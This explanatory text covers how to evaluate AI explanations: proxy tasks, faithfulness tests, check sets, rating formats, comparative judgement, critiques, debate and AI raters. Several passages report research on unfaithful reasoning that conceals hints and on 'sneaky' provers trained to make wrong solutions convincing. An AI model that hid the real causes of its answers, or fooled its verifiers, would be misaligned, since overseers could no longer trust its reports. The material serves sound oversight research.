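Before language models wrote most explanations, researchers often evaluated explanations by asking people which kind they preferred or trusted. They also commonly used proxy tasks, artificial tasks that stand in for the real decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both methods with a simulated AI that judged from photos whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. It explained its judgment either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. A quarter of its judgments were wrong.

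In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%), and 62% preferred the similar meals. In the real task, people made their own judgment of the fat content with the AI's help. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, the opposite of the result in the proxy task. These are their scores on the real task:

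| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. Few people did the real task, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect people found the ingredient lists tiring to check and accepted the AI's judgment instead. When they asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, 8 preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations. Raters whose only job is to evaluate explanations also pay attention to them, so their preferences may not match those of ordinary users.

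Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. It would be about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. Taken at face value, the table's figures imply that ingredient lists would give higher overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about 17% of the time, although people would still catch fewer errors with them. A designer should therefore report performance on right and wrong answers separately.

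### Predicting the model's next answer

None of these experiments tested whether an explanation was faithful, because an error in the text doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer. One way to test faithfulness is to check how well readers can predict the model's answers to new questions from its explanation, as in the example of the anchor thrown from a rowing boat. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability.

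The researchers measured precision, the share of readers' predictions that match the model's answers, and generality, the variety of questions the explanation applies to. Measuring generality is necessary because an explanation could get perfect precision by applying only to near copies of the original question.

A test of the canoe rationale might use ten new questions about boats and water. Suppose readers think the rationale implies an answer to eight of them, and the model gives that answer six times, for a precision of 6 / 8 = 0.75. Some of those correct predictions may come from the readers' general knowledge of AI models or from the answer "up" itself. If another group sees only the original question and answer, and predicts five of the same eight correctly, the rationale improved prediction by only one question in eight. A real test would need many more questions, chosen before anyone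 sees the model's answers.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that explanations from leading models at the time, including GPT-4, had low precision, and that precision did not correlate with plausibility. They concluded that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from yes-or-no questions to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarize news articles, but had much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

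A designer can run the same comparison on a new rating scheme. One group rates, say, 100 explanations for faithfulness, and a second group uses the explanations to predict the model's answers. The designer then checks whether higher-rated explanations lead to better predictions. The groups have to be separate because raters who have just seen their own predictions fail would probably lower their scores.

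Testing simulatability is a proxy task of the kind Buçinca and colleagues criticized. Their participants predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation but caught more of its errors with one. A good result on a simulatability test is therefore evidence that readers can anticipate the model's behavior, but only weak evidence that they will notice its errors.

### Planting a reason

In a more direct test, the designer gives the model a reason for its answer. The designer asks the canoe question many times, then asks it again with "I think it goes up" added. If the model answers "up" 10% of the time without the sentence and 70% of the time with it, the sentence caused at least (70 − 10) / 70, or 86%, of the second set of "up" answers. An explanation of one of these answers that mentions only rocks and water has probably left out the main cause. Cues with a very large effect work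 best, because the designer can't tell which 14% of the answers might have been "up" anyway.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), giving models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when A was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning models do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

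The explanations from these studies can also be used to test raters. The designer collects explanations of "up" answers given with the cue and without it, removes any that mention the cue, and has raters score the rest for faithfulness. Raters who don't see the cue should give the two sets about the same scores, which would show that the text alone reveals little about faithfulness. The designer then shows other raters the full question, including the cue. If these raters also score the two sets the same, their ratings contain no information about this kind of unfaithfulness.

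Training a rule into a model gives the developer control over many answers at once. For example, a developer could train a model to reject every loan application shorter than 50 words, then ask it to explain its rejections. Explanations that cite the applicant's income would be unfaithful, however sensible they sounded. The developer first has to check that the model follows the rule on new applications, for instance by using irrelevant sentences to lengthen a short application past 50 words and seeing whether the decision changes. Artificial rules may be easier or harder to spot than the reasons models pick up in ordinary training, so a good result with them doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere.

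An even easier control is to have a second model write a rationale after seeing only the question and the answer, as Palod and colleagues did. If faithfulness ratings can't distinguish this rationale from the model's own explanation, an audit shouldn't present them as measuring faithfulness. Asking people to look more closely at the model's own trace probably won't be enough, since the readers Levy and colleagues tested did barely better than guessing.

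Sun points out that tests of faithfulness can also contradict one another. Suppose the model answers "up" and explains that the user suggested it, but would have given the same answer without the suggestion. The explanation passes a test of whether it mentions the suggestion, but fails a test of whether removing the suggestion changes the answer. It may also do badly on simulatability, since a reader would expect the model to answer "down" if the user suggested "down". A designer should decide which test fits the intended use before collecting ratings, and name that test when reporting the results. Choosing afterwards makes it too easy to pick the test that agrees with the raters.

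### Building a check set

To measure hit rates regularly, a designer needs a check set, which is a collection of explanations with known faults. Exam boards use similar seed items to monitor examiners, but a check set is meant to test the whole scheme.

The best flawed explanations for testing raters are ones the system actually produced. The designer can collect them by having experts check a random sample of the system's work, including explanations that reach the right answer. Raters who look only at the answer will miss any false steps in these, like the ones Yeadon and colleagues found in physics solutions. Real errors are hard to find when a system makes few of them. The designer can also edit a false step into a sound explanation, or ask a model to argue for a wrong answer, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* did. But edited errors can stand out from the surrounding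 text, and a model told to argue for a wrong answer may make different mistakes from one that reaches a wrong answer on its own. If the set includes some errors from each source, the designer can compare how often raters catch each kind and see whether the artificial ones are too easy.

The errors should be about as hard to find as those in the system's ordinary work. A random sample of real errors has roughly the right difficulty without further selection. Dropping the items on which experts took a long time to agree is misleading because those may be the ones that matter most, and so is including only items that most people get wrong. The designer can record how long an expert needed to find each error and report hit rates for easy and hard errors separately.

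The sound explanations need checking too. Suppose raters really have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, but 5% of the supposedly sound explanations contain an error the experts missed. The false alarm rate will then appear to be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80% = 13.5%, because raters who catch those errors are recorded as raising false alarms. An expert should recheck any "sound" explanation that several raters reject, and a few that nobody rejects, so that the corrections don't all go in the raters' favour.

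The share of flawed explanations in the set involves a compromise. Estimating a hit rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 flawed explanations. If half the set is flawed, 124 explanations are enough, but at a realistic rate of 5% the set would need 1,240. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the results look like this:

| Share of explanations that are flawed | Flawed among those approved | Flawed among those rejected |
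|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 89% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% |

When 5% of the explanations are flawed, most of the ones that raters reject are sound. Someone who saw only the results from the set where half were flawed would trust rejections far too much and approvals too little.

The table assumes that the hit rate stays the same when errors become rare, which is doubtful. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on why consistent checking becomes harder to sustain as AI improves, since people must put effort into reviewing work that is almost always right. Raters who expect half the explanations to be flawed will search harder than raters who haven't found a mistake all week. The designer can test for this by using a half-flawed set for the main estimate and also hiding some of its flawed explanations in the raters' ordinary work. If the hit rate is 80%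 in the test and 55% in ordinary work, the lower figure is the one to use.

A check set loses its value when raters remember the items or discuss them. It can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then avoid those errors but keep making others. To guard against this, the designer can collect a large pool of items at the start, divide it randomly into batches, and use one new batch each month alongside an old one. Because the batches are random, they should be about equally difficult. If raters catch 85% of the errors in the old batch and 65% in the new one, they probably remember the old items, and the designer should retire that batch.

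The pool of known errors also goes out of date. A new model makes different mistakes from the old one, and training on human ratings can make its mistakes harder for people to notice. Each major new version therefore needs a fresh sample of errors from its own explanations.

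## Choosing the question put to raters

What raters catch also depends on what the form asks them. Most forms ask for a score on a scale, a choice between two explanations, answers to a checklist, or the first false step. The canoe rationale can show how these formats differ. It has three steps:

1. While the rock is in the canoe, it isn't touching the water, so it takes up no room in the pool.
2. Once it is under water, it pushes aside its own volume of water, which raises the level.
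3. The canoe floats a little higher without the rock, but it is still in the pool, so this doesn't change the level.

Suppose a second AI system answers "down" and explains, in clumsier words, that the canoe now pushes aside less water and that this matters more than the rock does.

| Format | Question | A physics teacher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How correct is the reasoning, from 1 to 5? | 2 |
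| Comparison | Which of the two explanations has the better reasoning? | The one for "down" |
| Checklist | Does it mention that the canoe displaces less water without the rock? Does it compare this reduction with the rock's volume? | No to both |
| First false step | Which step is the first false one, if any? | Step 3 |

An undergraduate who thinks the level rises would probably give the rationale a 4 or 5, prefer it to the other explanation and find no false step. The same undergraduate could still answer the checklist correctly, because a physicist has already decided what to look for, while the other three formats rely on the rater's own knowledge of physics.

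A rater can give a score in seconds after reading the text, and an auditor can compare it directly with a pass mark. But a rating scale does not reduce severity, halo or fluency bias.

### Turning choices into scores

Exam researchers call scoring by comparison comparative judgement. Raters see many pairs of texts and pick the better one in each, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for every text. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which developers also use to fit reward models:

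P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(A) − θ(B))))

Here θ is the quality of an explanation in logits. Suppose raters compare each pair of three explanations 30 times. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. The odds of A beating B are 2 to 1, so A's θ is ln 2 = 0.69 higher than B's. B's θ is 0.69 higher than C's for the same reason. A's θ should then be 1.39 higher than C's, which means odds of 4 to 1, or 24 wins out of 30. Real data rarely fit this well, so software looks for the values of θ that make the observed choices most likely. Raters don't need to judge every pair. Even if nobody had compared A with C, the model could have estimated the gap between them from their results against B.

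When raters compare two explanations, only the difference θ(A) − θ(B) matters, as with reward models, so a rater's severity toward both cancels out. Comparison also removes differences in how much of a rating scale each rater uses.

Fluency bias doesn't cancel, because it affects the two explanations differently. If f is the extra credit an explanation gets for polish, the difference becomes θ(A) − θ(B) + f(A) − f(B). Suppose the explanation for "down" has a 1.0 advantage in reasoning, and the canoe rationale has a 1.5 advantage from polish. Raters will then choose the sound explanation only 38% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would make the wrong order look more certain.

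Comparison also lacks a fixed standard, since raters must choose one explanation even when both are bad. A designer can supply a standard by including an explanation that experts consider just good enough to pass. An explanation that raters prefer to this one half the time is at the pass mark, and one they prefer 73% of the time is one logit above it.

Raters would struggle to compare the canoe rationale with an explanation of a chemical reaction. An auditor who wants to rank systems should therefore have raters compare the systems' explanations for the same question. This also prevents a system from ranking higher just because it got easier questions.

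### How well comparison works in exams

In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin tested three ways of ordering 60 answers to each of three history questions: ordinary marking, ranking the whole set by hand, and comparison. The ranking and comparison tasks used 12 to 15 examiners for each question. The three methods produced similar orders, with correlations of at least 0.84. On average, they predicted candidates' marks on another history paper about equally well.

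The comparison scores, each combining more than 20 judgments, had a reliability of 0.87 or 0.88. Two examiners' marks correlated at only about 0.53, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average mark from seven examiners would have a reliability of about 0.89.

Asking raters to compare may add little beyond the extra judgments it collects. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher used 150 English essays that one group of examiners had compared and another group of 17 had marked. They replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, in which the winner was the essay that one of the 17 markers had marked higher. Scores from the artificial comparisons predicted the students' other English results about as well as scores from the real ones. Adjusting the marks for each examiner's severity and use of the scale also removed almost half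 of comparison's advantage over a single mark.

Essay length had a similar relationship with scores under both methods. This is consistent with comparison neither adding nor removing a preference for length, although some of the relationship may reflect real differences in quality.

The evidence on whether comparison is faster than marking is mixed. In Benton and Gallacher's data, each comparison took 3.5 minutes and counted toward two essays. With 13.4 comparisons per essay, this came to about 23 minutes per essay, yet the scores predicted other results only as well as double marking, which took an estimated 14 minutes. Holmes and colleagues calculated that comparison could match double marking in 12.5 minutes per answer instead of up to 30. But they assumed, without timing it, that marking took about as long as ranking. Their estimate also used only five comparisons per answer, close to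 the point where the model stopped working properly.

Across 49 earlier assessments, reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per text, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), Kinnear, Jones and Davies analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per text are generally enough. At that rate, 100 explanations would need 500 comparisons, since each comparison involves two texts. They also recommend requiring a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7, which ten comparisons per text won't always achieve. In Walland and Benton's study of English essays, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (2026), ten comparisons per essay gave a reliability of 0.75, and it took 14 to pass 0.8.

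### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Some comparison systems choose pairs adaptively, by matching texts that have done about equally well so far. A close contest provides more information than a mismatch, so this should reduce the number of comparisons. But it also distorts the usual reliability figure, called scale separation reliability:

(V − E) / V

V is the variance of the estimated θ values, and E is their average error variance. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Bramley and Wheadon simulated adaptive pairing and found that this figure could exceed 0.8 even when the choices were random.

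For example, if raters compare eight equally good explanations in pairs and choose by tossing a coin, four explanations win in the first round. Adaptive pairing then matches these winners with one another. An explanation that wins again has beaten another winner, so the model raises its estimated quality further. A loss to one of the early losers would suggest that its first wins were luck, but it is unlikely to be paired with them. The estimates spread apart, and the formula treats much of that spread as real differences in quality.

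Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, 0.82 when examiners compared every essay in a subset with every other, and 0.70 in a separate study without adaptive pairing. Yet the scores from that separate study correlated slightly better with a senior examiner's marks.

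According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such findings led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Random pairing is the safer choice for AI explanations. A designer who needs adaptive pairing can run it separately with two groups of raters and correlate the two sets of scores, because chance errors in one group won't affect the other group's scores.

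### Comparing explanations and arguments

Researchers have also used comparison to assess written mathematics. In *Do mathematicians and undergraduates agree about explanation quality?* (2022), Evans, Mejía‑Ramos and Inglis collected ten explanations by mathematicians. A group of 16 mathematicians and a group of 32 undergraduates each made 320 comparisons. Both groups judged reliably, and their results were largely consistent with each other. But each group made 64 comparisons per explanation, far more than most designers could collect. The explanations were also presumably sound, so the agreement is weak evidence that undergraduates would notice a false step.

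Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, used comparisons to rank students' and mathematicians' written answers to the title question. They found that the method was reliable and that mathematicians broadly agreed on what makes a good answer.

To test whether comparison picks out correct reasoning, researchers need problems with known answers. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023), Marcoci, Webb and colleagues had 218 crowd workers and six experts in reasoning choose between rationales that teams of people wrote for logic, probability and other problems. When one rationale supported a more accurate answer than the other, crowd workers chose it 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%. The experts saw only nine of the 17 problems. In a set of rationales that both groups judged, the rates were 66% for crowd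 workers and 76% for experts.

Raters did worse than these averages on some problems. On one critical reasoning problem, crowd workers chose the rationale for the right answer only 36% of the time, although most teams had solved it. With 17 problems, a result this low may be partly due to chance. But experts also did badly on a probability problem that few teams had solved, choosing the more accurate answer 44% of the time.

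The median comparison took only about 9 seconds for crowd workers and 14 for experts, mostly because they had already read the rationales in earlier pairs. Familiarity with the texts would also save time when raters compare several AI systems' explanations of the same answer. But a rater who decides in 9 seconds may be relying on a first impression, which may depend more on the writing than the reasoning.

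### Checklists

A checklist limits differences in what raters look for and how much weight they give it. It can also reduce the halo effect, because a rater who likes the canoe rationale still has to record that it never mentions the smaller displacement. Some differences in severity remain, since one rater may accept a hint of the required point while another insists on a clear statement.

Detailed criteria worked well in the California science tests, where raters caused almost none of the error. They helped less with the history questions Holmes and colleagues studied. When examiners used the mark scheme, their marks had an average correlation of 0.57 with the senior examiner's. When they ranked answers using a simple diagram of the qualities of a good answer, the correlation was 0.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mark schemes can also produce clusters of marks just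 below a level when many answers lack one feature that the level requires.

Experts don't always agree on the items either. *IMProofBench* (2025) tests AI models on research-level mathematics, and several people independently graded the models' answers to 43 of its questions. They used a grade from 0 to 3 and eight yes-or-no categories:

| Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The end result is correct | 93.7% |
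| The answer shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| The answer contains incorrect logic | 66.7% |
| Overall grade, exact match | 56.2% |
| Overall grade, within one point | 89.6% |

A difficult judgment is still difficult when it is posed as a yes-or-no checklist item. If two graders say "yes" equally often, they will agree on such an item at least half the time by chance, so agreement of 66.7% corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.33.

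*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports similar results for scientists who evaluated criticisms from human and AI peer reviews. Pairs of experts agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was, rated on three levels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was nearly the same for both questions, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Two experts who each called a random 89% of the criticisms correct would agree on correctness 80% of the time by chance.

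A checklist can also penalize a valid argument that its writer didn't expect. Suppose an AI system explains that the water supports the rock's full weight while the rock is in the canoe, but that the pool floor supports part of it once the rock is on the bottom, so the water level falls. This explanation is sound, but it fails both items on the canoe checklist. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI grades university-level proofs, tells its human experts to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it takes a different route from the reference solution. Following that instruction requires expertise, so it makes a checklist less useful for lay raters.

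A checklist also won't stop fluency bias if raters can answer its items from a general impression. A rubric for essays on globalization, for example, raised the score of the well-written essay relative to the other. It is safer to have raters check whether specific statements are present. Such checklists take time to write because nearly every question needs its own, so they suit schemes in which many systems answer the same questions.

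### Marking the first false step

Asking raters to identify the first false step gives an answer that others can check. If a rater picks step 3 of the canoe rationale, a physics teacher can confirm it in under a minute. A rater's general harshness or overall impression of the explanation has little effect on the answer, and polished writing matters only if it hides the error. However, a rater who doesn't know the physics will still miss the error and answer "none".

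The main problem is getting raters to agree on where the error is. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators agreed on the first false step only half as often as they agreed on whether a physics solution contained an error. This may be because raters can find the same mistake but place it at different steps. In the canoe rationale, a strict rater could choose step 1, because the rock makes the canoe sit lower and so does take up room in the pool indirectly. Another could choose step 2, because the water level doesn't rise overall.

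A designer can reduce such disagreements by telling raters to read each step in the way that makes most sense and to mark the first one that is still false on that reading. Raters should also say in a sentence what is wrong, so that the designer can count two answers as a match if they describe the same error. The form needs an option for a missing step, since an argument can fail even if every sentence in it is true.

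Proof grading relies heavily on written reasons and discussion. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges labeled AI-written proofs correct or incorrect, gave reasons and could comment on individual sentences. They had detailed instructions for handling minor omissions and shortcuts, and they flagged less than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. Judges can be confident and still disagree, though. The graders in *IMProofBench* also had to settle on an answer, and they disagreed about whether the logic was wrong a third of the time.

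Partial credit is another source of disagreement. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts used marking schemes to grade AI proofs from 0 to 7, and two of them independently graded more than 40% of the proofs. The experts differed slightly on grades from 1 to 6 and settled these differences through discussion. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions separately, then reviewed their disagreements together and agreed on one grade for each. Reliability should be measured using the grades given before discussion, because afterwards only one agreed grade remains.

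Careful proof grading takes a lot of expert time. The 48 experts for *QEDBENCH* worked over 1,000 hours in total, giving scores and reasons and marking where the errors were. Each expert graded only problems from their own field. Where possible, two people graded each problem, and a third settled disputes. An auditor could save expert time by first asking only whether an explanation contains an error, then asking for the error's location only in the explanations that experts reject.

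### Trading detail for more raters

Another way to save time is to ask for less detailed scores. Examiners often choose a level for an essay and then a precise mark within it. Walland and Benton tested "levels-only" marking, in which examiners choose just the level. English examiners gave each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organization and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. Other sets of 150 essays went to comparison and to ranking in packs of ten. The last column below is the correlation with the students' marks on a similar essay:

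| Method | Minutes per essay | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme, one examiner | 8.9 | Not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only, one examiner | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only, three examiners | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ten comparisons | 18.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ranking in three packs | 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Three examiners choosing levels took about as long as one using the full mark scheme, and their average predicted the score on the other essay significantly better. Differences among the three new methods were not significant. The correlations are a fairer comparison than the reliability figures, which are on different scales. However, the correlations also come from different essays.

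*Multiple marking using the Levels-only method for A level English Literature* (Ireland and de Groot, 2023) tested the method on a whole exam paper with longer essays. The method cut the marking time per paper from 22.9 to 10.8 minutes, so two examiners could mark a paper in the time one had taken, but three could not. Reliability was 0.68 with one examiner and 0.81 with two. The average of two examiners correlated with marks on another literature paper at 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the original marks.

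The savings may be smaller in a real exam, because both studies compared a research exercise with live marking. Examiners using levels in the second study also wrote no comments, and some felt less certain of their decisions.

A designer could ask raters to judge the accuracy of an AI explanation using four described levels instead of a score out of 20, and use the time saved to add more raters. This would save little time if raters spend most of it checking the physics rather than deciding between a 13 and a 14. Adding raters reduces the effects of individual raters' severity or carelessness, but not of a mistake they all make.

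### Matching the format to the purpose

Where Walland and Benton had figures, the times in this table are for the kind of essays they used. Technical explanations may take much longer.

| Purpose | Format | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best explanation of one answer, or ranking systems | Comparison of random pairs | Severity, uneven use of the scale | Fluency bias, shared mistakes, no fixed standard | About 18 minutes per text for ten comparisons |
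| Judging clarity or usefulness against a standard | Scale with a few described levels, two or three raters | Random error, through averaging | Halo, fluency bias, some severity | About 3 minutes per rater |
| Checking for required facts or warnings, especially with lay raters | Checklist of specific statements, written by experts | Differences in what raters look for, some halo | Errors not on the list, rejection of unexpected but valid arguments | Short per text, plus writing a list for each question |
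| Finding out whether reasoning is sound and where it fails | First false step, marked by experts with reasons | Halo, most severity | Errors the experts miss, disagreement about location | Usually the longest, since experts must check every step |

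## Giving raters AI help, or replacing some of them

Raters have limited knowledge and time, regardless of the questions on the rating form. An AI system can help them find errors or score explanations itself, but it will sometimes be wrong in either role. A designer therefore needs to know whether AI help leads raters to catch more errors or only to reject more explanations.

### Written critiques

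A critique is a comment that points out a problem. For the canoe rationale, it might be "Step 3 is false, because a canoe that floats higher displaces less water." An undergraduate who would never have noticed this error may still see that the critique is right. The method depends on critiques being easier to check than errors are to find.

An early test at OpenAI used summaries of stories and articles. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list everything wrong with a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques by an AI model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and made hard to spot. These are the results for those summaries, as judged by their writers:

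| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People caught more real flaws, and they don't seem to have accepted the model's suggestions indiscriminately. But they also wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The experiment had no set of summaries known to be sound, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated. AI help lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and some of that drop may have come from invalid critiques.

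In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported far more trivial problems and nonexistent bugs than they did.

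Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but didn't find more bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters scored "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some second raters may also have believed a false critique.

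Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Today's models are much stronger, but a designer still has to test how raters respond to wrong critiques. The designer can do this by attaching false critiques to some of the sound explanations in the check set. If the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 40%, raters are trusting the critiques instead of checking them.

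### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The adviser's argument is much like an ordinary AI explanation.

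Much of the early research on debate used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In one such study, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped both people and weaker models find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly. Raters of AI explanations usually have the same information as the AI, too. In the canoe example, they can see all the relevant text but lack knowledge of physics.

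*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Debate led to significantly more accurate judgments than a single adviser did. The adviser reduced accuracy most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when it contradicted people who held mainstream views on COVID-19. Since the adviser was wrong whenever the person it contradicted was right, many of these people gave up a correct answer.

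Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as research on mirror life. Their experiments had 507 human participants. They chose people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and then picked again:

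| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started unusually low. People who guess will move back toward 50% on a second try, and with around 90 people in the group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The difference in final scores between debate and the single adviser could also easily be due to chance.

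Confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Of all the people who judged alone after a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, but a simple vote did well. Designers who use debate should therefore probably collect separate verdicts and count them.

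### Retrieved sources

An AI assistant can also find evidence and leave the judgment to the rater. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers check claims with either AI explanations or passages from a search engine. The workers relied too much on explanations that were wrong, and the researchers concluded that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages.

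*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Google DeepMind, where people checked facts in AI answers. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they trusted it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

These results fit the earlier experiment in which ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only when sources were included. But sources are most useful for checking facts. An undergraduate could learn from a page on buoyancy that a floating canoe displaces its own weight in water, but would still have to apply this to step 3.

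### Explanations trained to be easier to check

Instead of helping the rater, a developer can change the explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. Their training repeats two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the verifier finds convincing.

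The next verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, which makes it harder to fool.

To test the effect on people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgments. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors grew slower and less accurate at judging them. When training included the verifier, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. However, this model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers.

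Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so approving more solutions can't explain the improvement. But the wrong solutions in this test were mistakes the model made when its task was to solve the problem correctly. Sneaky solutions appeared only in a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute for each and got worse at judging them as the model's training went on. The pilot showed the training rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results, and fatigue alone could explain the decline.

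The method needs problems with known answers and a verifier of a suitable size. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but it became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The method also doesn't make explanations faithful, because a solution is legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, even if it doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

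### Severity and halo in AI raters

AI raters are cheap enough to score everything, and developers commonly choose them by how well their scores correlate with people's. But correlation doesn't measure whether a rater scores higher or lower than people overall, because subtracting 200 points from every score would leave it unchanged. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve AI models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, yet Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it.

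Differences this large are unusual among trained people. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the eleven AI raters spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters will spread further apart than two, but the AI raters' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large.

With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from the harshest of the cheap models. Correcting that model's average severity with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on their human scores. The correction removes only a constant offset, so the model's scores for particular essays still differ from the human ones.

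The offset can also change between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than version 4.5 had. Anyone who scored last year's explanations with one version and this year's with another could mistake such a change for a decline in quality. Rescoring the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

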